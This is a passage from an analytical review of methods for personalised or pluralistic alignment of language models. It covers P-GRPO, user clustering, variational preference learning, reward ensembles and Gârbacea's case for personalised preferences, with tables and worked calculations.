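R is the answer's reward, and μ_G and σ_G are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in that batch of answers. P-GRPO replaces them with the mean and standard deviation of all rewards so far for the user's cluster:

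P-GRPO advantage = (R − μ_p) / σ_p

Suppose a cluster's rewards have averaged 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and three new answers score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. GRPO gives them advantages of −1.2, 0 and 1.2, so it discourages the first. P-GRPO gives them 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, because all three score above the cluster's past average. P-GRPO needs to store only three running numbers per cluster.

Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary GRPO favours dominant preferences. Their explanation is not fully convincing, because GRPO only compares answers to the same prompt for the same user, so it never compares a minority user's rewards with a majority user's. They also give an example in which answers either pass or fail, and three groups have pass rates of 90%, 10% and 50%. The average size of GRPO's advantages is 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0, so the third group has the most influence on training. But if each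 group's pass rate is the same on every prompt, P-GRPO's formula gives the same three numbers, so it wouldn't correct the imbalance.

A simpler reason for the gains may be that GRPO learns nothing from a batch in which every answer gets the same reward, since all the advantages are zero. P-GRPO can still learn from such a batch by comparing its rewards with the cluster's past rewards.

The main experiment used MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings. A language model read a user's profile and viewing history and predicted which of four films the user watched next. The researchers formed the clusters from age, gender and occupation, so the experiment doesn't test clustering by value preferences. To see whether the clusters mattered, they replaced some or all of the cluster labels used in training with random ones. They also varied the number of clusters.

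| Training | Clusters | Labels replaced | Accuracy | Gap between best and worst cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | – | – | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| P-GRPO | 1 | none | 73.0% | 10.1 |
| P-GRPO | 10 | none | 75.7% | 11.3 |
| P-GRPO | 10 | 50% | 74.3% | 12.0 |
| P-GRPO | 10 | 75% | 73.9% | 18.7 |
| P-GRPO | 10 | 100% | 72.0% | 18.4 |
| P-GRPO | 20 | none | 75.7% | 6.9 |
| P-GRPO | 25 | none | 76.1% | 9.4 |
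| P-GRPO | 50 | none | 74.1% | 26.9 |

The random labels are a useful control, which many clustering studies lack. With ten meaningless clusters the gain almost disappears, so the improvement depends on who is in each cluster. Using reward history without any division of users accounts for about 1.1 points of the 3.8-point gain, and the ten demographic clusters for the other 2.7. Some mislabelling is tolerable, because nearly two-thirds of the gain survives when half the labels are random. (Elsewhere the paper gives accuracies of 65.8% and 63.8% for what seems to be the same comparison, without explaining the difference.)

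The accuracy gap between the best and worst clusters is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues write that it moves back towards GRPO's level as the labels get noisier, but it is about six points wider than GRPO's when at least 75% of the labels are random. They attribute the wide gap with 50 clusters to a shortage of data in each one. Chance could also contribute, if they measured the gap across the same clusters they used in training. If 2,000 test choices were spread evenly over the clusters and the true accuracy were 75% in every cluster, chance alone would produce an expected gap of about 9 points with ten clusters and 31 with fifty.

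Another experiment varied how distinct the clusters were by making seven simulated reviewers with different writing styles progressively more alike. As they became more alike, P-GRPO's average reward fell from 0.657 to 0.613. The researchers conclude that the method safely turns into ordinary GRPO when clusters overlap. But they give no GRPO results for these reviewers, so the reward might have fallen only because the writing task became harder. Their formula also doesn't support the explanation that a smaller spread within clusters makes P-GRPO behave like GRPO, because dividing by a smaller σ_p makes the advantages larger.

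### Placing a new user

A system with separate policies has to decide which one to give a new user. It can infer this from the user's first few choices, as in the E-step of EM. Chakraborty and colleagues used their trained reward models to assign 20 new simulated annotators per pair of groups. A model that takes a profile as input, like Wang and colleagues', needs a new user's profile but not a cluster label.

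Assigning a user to the wrong cluster does more harm when the clusters' policies differ more. Suppose users score their own cluster's policy 8 and the other cluster's 2, and everyone scores a compromise policy 6. If a user belongs to a cluster with probability p, giving them its policy has an expected score of 8p + 2(1 − p). This is higher than 6 only when p is above two-thirds, so until then the system should use the compromise.

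Members of small clusters take longer to reach that threshold. Suppose a cluster contains 10% of users, and its members give its typical answer to a disputed question 80% of the time, while everyone else gives that answer 20% of the time. After one typical answer, the probability that a user belongs to the small cluster is 31%. It rises to 64% after two and 88% after three. A member of the large cluster starts with a 90% probability of belonging to it and gets the right policy without answering anything. Unless the system uses the compromise for all newcomers, members of the small cluster start with the large cluster's policy.

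Users could correct such mistakes themselves, and Wang and colleagues recommend letting people see their assigned group, change it and opt out of personalisation.

### Methods without fixed groups

Some methods don't assign people to clusters. Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, represents each person as a point in a continuous space. An encoder network takes some of the person's choices and outputs a probability distribution over possible positions, which is wide if the choices reveal little. The reward model then takes a position as an additional input. People can differ by any amount, and there are no boundaries that could put someone in the wrong group. However, the positions have no labels, and an auditor can't examine every one.

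Wang and colleagues compared this approach directly with P-GRPO on MovieLens:

| Method | Accuracy | p-value against GRPO | Gap between best and worst cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | – | 12.5 points |
| Variational preference learning | 75.3% | 0.054 | 23.2 |
| P-GRPO, 10 clusters | 75.7% | 0.009 | 11.3 |

The two personalised methods, P-GRPO and variational preference learning, are almost equally accurate. Wang and colleagues stress that only P-GRPO's gain is statistically significant, but they report no test between the two, so this doesn't show that P-GRPO is better. The methods differ more clearly in the gap between clusters. Variational preference learning raised the average but left some demographic clusters much further behind. The comparison uses only one dataset, and it favours P-GRPO because P-GRPO used the same groups in training.

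PAL, a method Chen and colleagues published in 2025, stays closer to clustering. It learns a few prototypes, which are typical sets of preferences, and describes each person as a mixture of them, such as 70% one prototype and 30% another. The mixture means that the person's tastes really are in between, and more answers make the 70/30 split more certain. A soft assignment in soft EM looks similar, but a probability of 0.7 there expresses uncertainty about which group the person belongs to, which fades as the person gives more answers. Halpern and colleagues still list PAL among the methods that rely on groups.

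Reward bases, the shared reward functions in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, go further in the same direction because a person's weights on them can be negative. Developers learn the shared functions once from a large dataset. To add a person, they then fit only a few weights, with a penalty that keeps the weights from becoming extreme when the person has made few comparisons. With 20 comparisons per simulated person, the fitted reward functions ranked pairs of new answers correctly 86% to 91% of the time. This was an easy test because the researchers gave the learner the six moral dimensions they had used to build the simulated people, so it didn't have to discover them.

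Easy updates are useful when values change. The paper proposes recruiting new people at regular intervals and keeping only those from the last ω intervals on the jury. If values shift by at most δ per interval, measured as a distance between populations, outdated jurors add at most (ω − 1)δ/2 to the jury's error. For a jury drawn from five intervals with a maximum shift of 0.1, that is at most 0.2. A longer window lets the jury include more people but makes it more out of date. Clusters can go out of date in the same way, and a group that emerges later may need a new reward model as well as new members.

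Halpern and colleagues use calibrated ensembles to try to match the split of opinion on each comparison, without modeling individuals. They add reward functions one at a time and train each on the errors left by the earlier ones. In theory, the number of functions needed for a given average squared error doesn't depend on the size of the population, although finding a perfect set is computationally intractable in general.

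On four datasets, ensembles of two to four reward functions were better calibrated than any single reward function that always picks one side. Such a function is easy to beat when opinion is divided. If 63% of annotators prefer one answer, a function that always picks it is off by 37 points on that comparison. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict 63% directly, so the result doesn't show that several reward functions predict the split better than one ordinary model. Unlike a single model, an ensemble provides several coherent points of view from which to train policies.

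The method needs no record of who made which choice, but it needs several annotators for every comparison, and most preference datasets have only one. It also can't be used to determine which policy a particular user would like. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove reward functions that disagree unusually often with the population without losing much calibration. They intend this as protection against extreme views, but it may also remove the reward function of an unusual minority, which is the group max-min would prioritize.

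### The argument for personal preferences

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that developers should stop training for an average user. She says this user may not exist, and that a chatbot trained for such a user satisfies everyone only partly. She also draws a general lesson from Arrow's theorem, that no way of combining different preferences is neutral, though she acknowledges that the theorem's formal conditions don't carry over directly to RLHF.

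The problem grows with the number of ways people differ. Suppose users split 60/40 on how formal, how detailed and how direct an answer should be, and these splits are independent. Only 22% of users are in the majority on all three, and 6% are in the minority on all three. Gârbacea also cites gains of 15% to 30% for personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised language tasks.

Most of this is an argument against a single model and doesn't help us choose between clusters and individual models. In her illustration, users gather in separate regions and the average falls in the empty space between them, which suits clustering best. Her case against clusters would be stronger if people differed independently in many ways. Ten independent yes-or-no preferences produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for each to have its own cluster, whereas a method with personal weights needs only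 ten numbers per person.

One objection to tailoring models to individuals is that each person supplies too little data. Gârbacea replies that models can adapt to a user from a few examples, and that a single graphics processor can serve thousands of small personal add-ons to a shared language model. She accepts that new users remain a problem. Her reply works because these methods, like clustering, share most of what they learn across people. It doesn't answer the objection for completely separate models, although in the simulated robot experiments these began to outperform clustering on one robot body once each user had supplied 500 labels.

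Auditing is a more serious difficulty. If everyone has a slightly different chatbot, regulators can't easily determine how "the chatbot" behaves or hold its maker to a common standard. Gârbacea calls the choice between personalisation and common standards a false dichotomy, because a system can personalise its style while keeping the same commitments to accuracy and safety. But an auditor would still have to check those commitments across millions of variants. The interpretable preference models, independent audits and adversarial testing she proposes would help. Clusters would still make the job much easier, because an auditor can test three policies thoroughly but can only sample from a million.

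She also sets limits on what developers should personalise. She would let them vary tone, format and level of detail freely, but require them to keep factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection of third parties the same for everyone. On value-laden topics, she would allow personalisation only with transparency, user control and safeguards against reinforcing harmful patterns.

Clusters based on people's values mostly concern that middle category, so they need the same safeguards. A cluster policy that only gives its members answers they like could create the filter bubbles that Gârbacea fears from personal models, except that many people would share each bubble. She points out that a single model for everyone has the opposite problem, citing a study in which heavy use of language models increased the number of essays that stayed neutral on contested questions by almost 70%.
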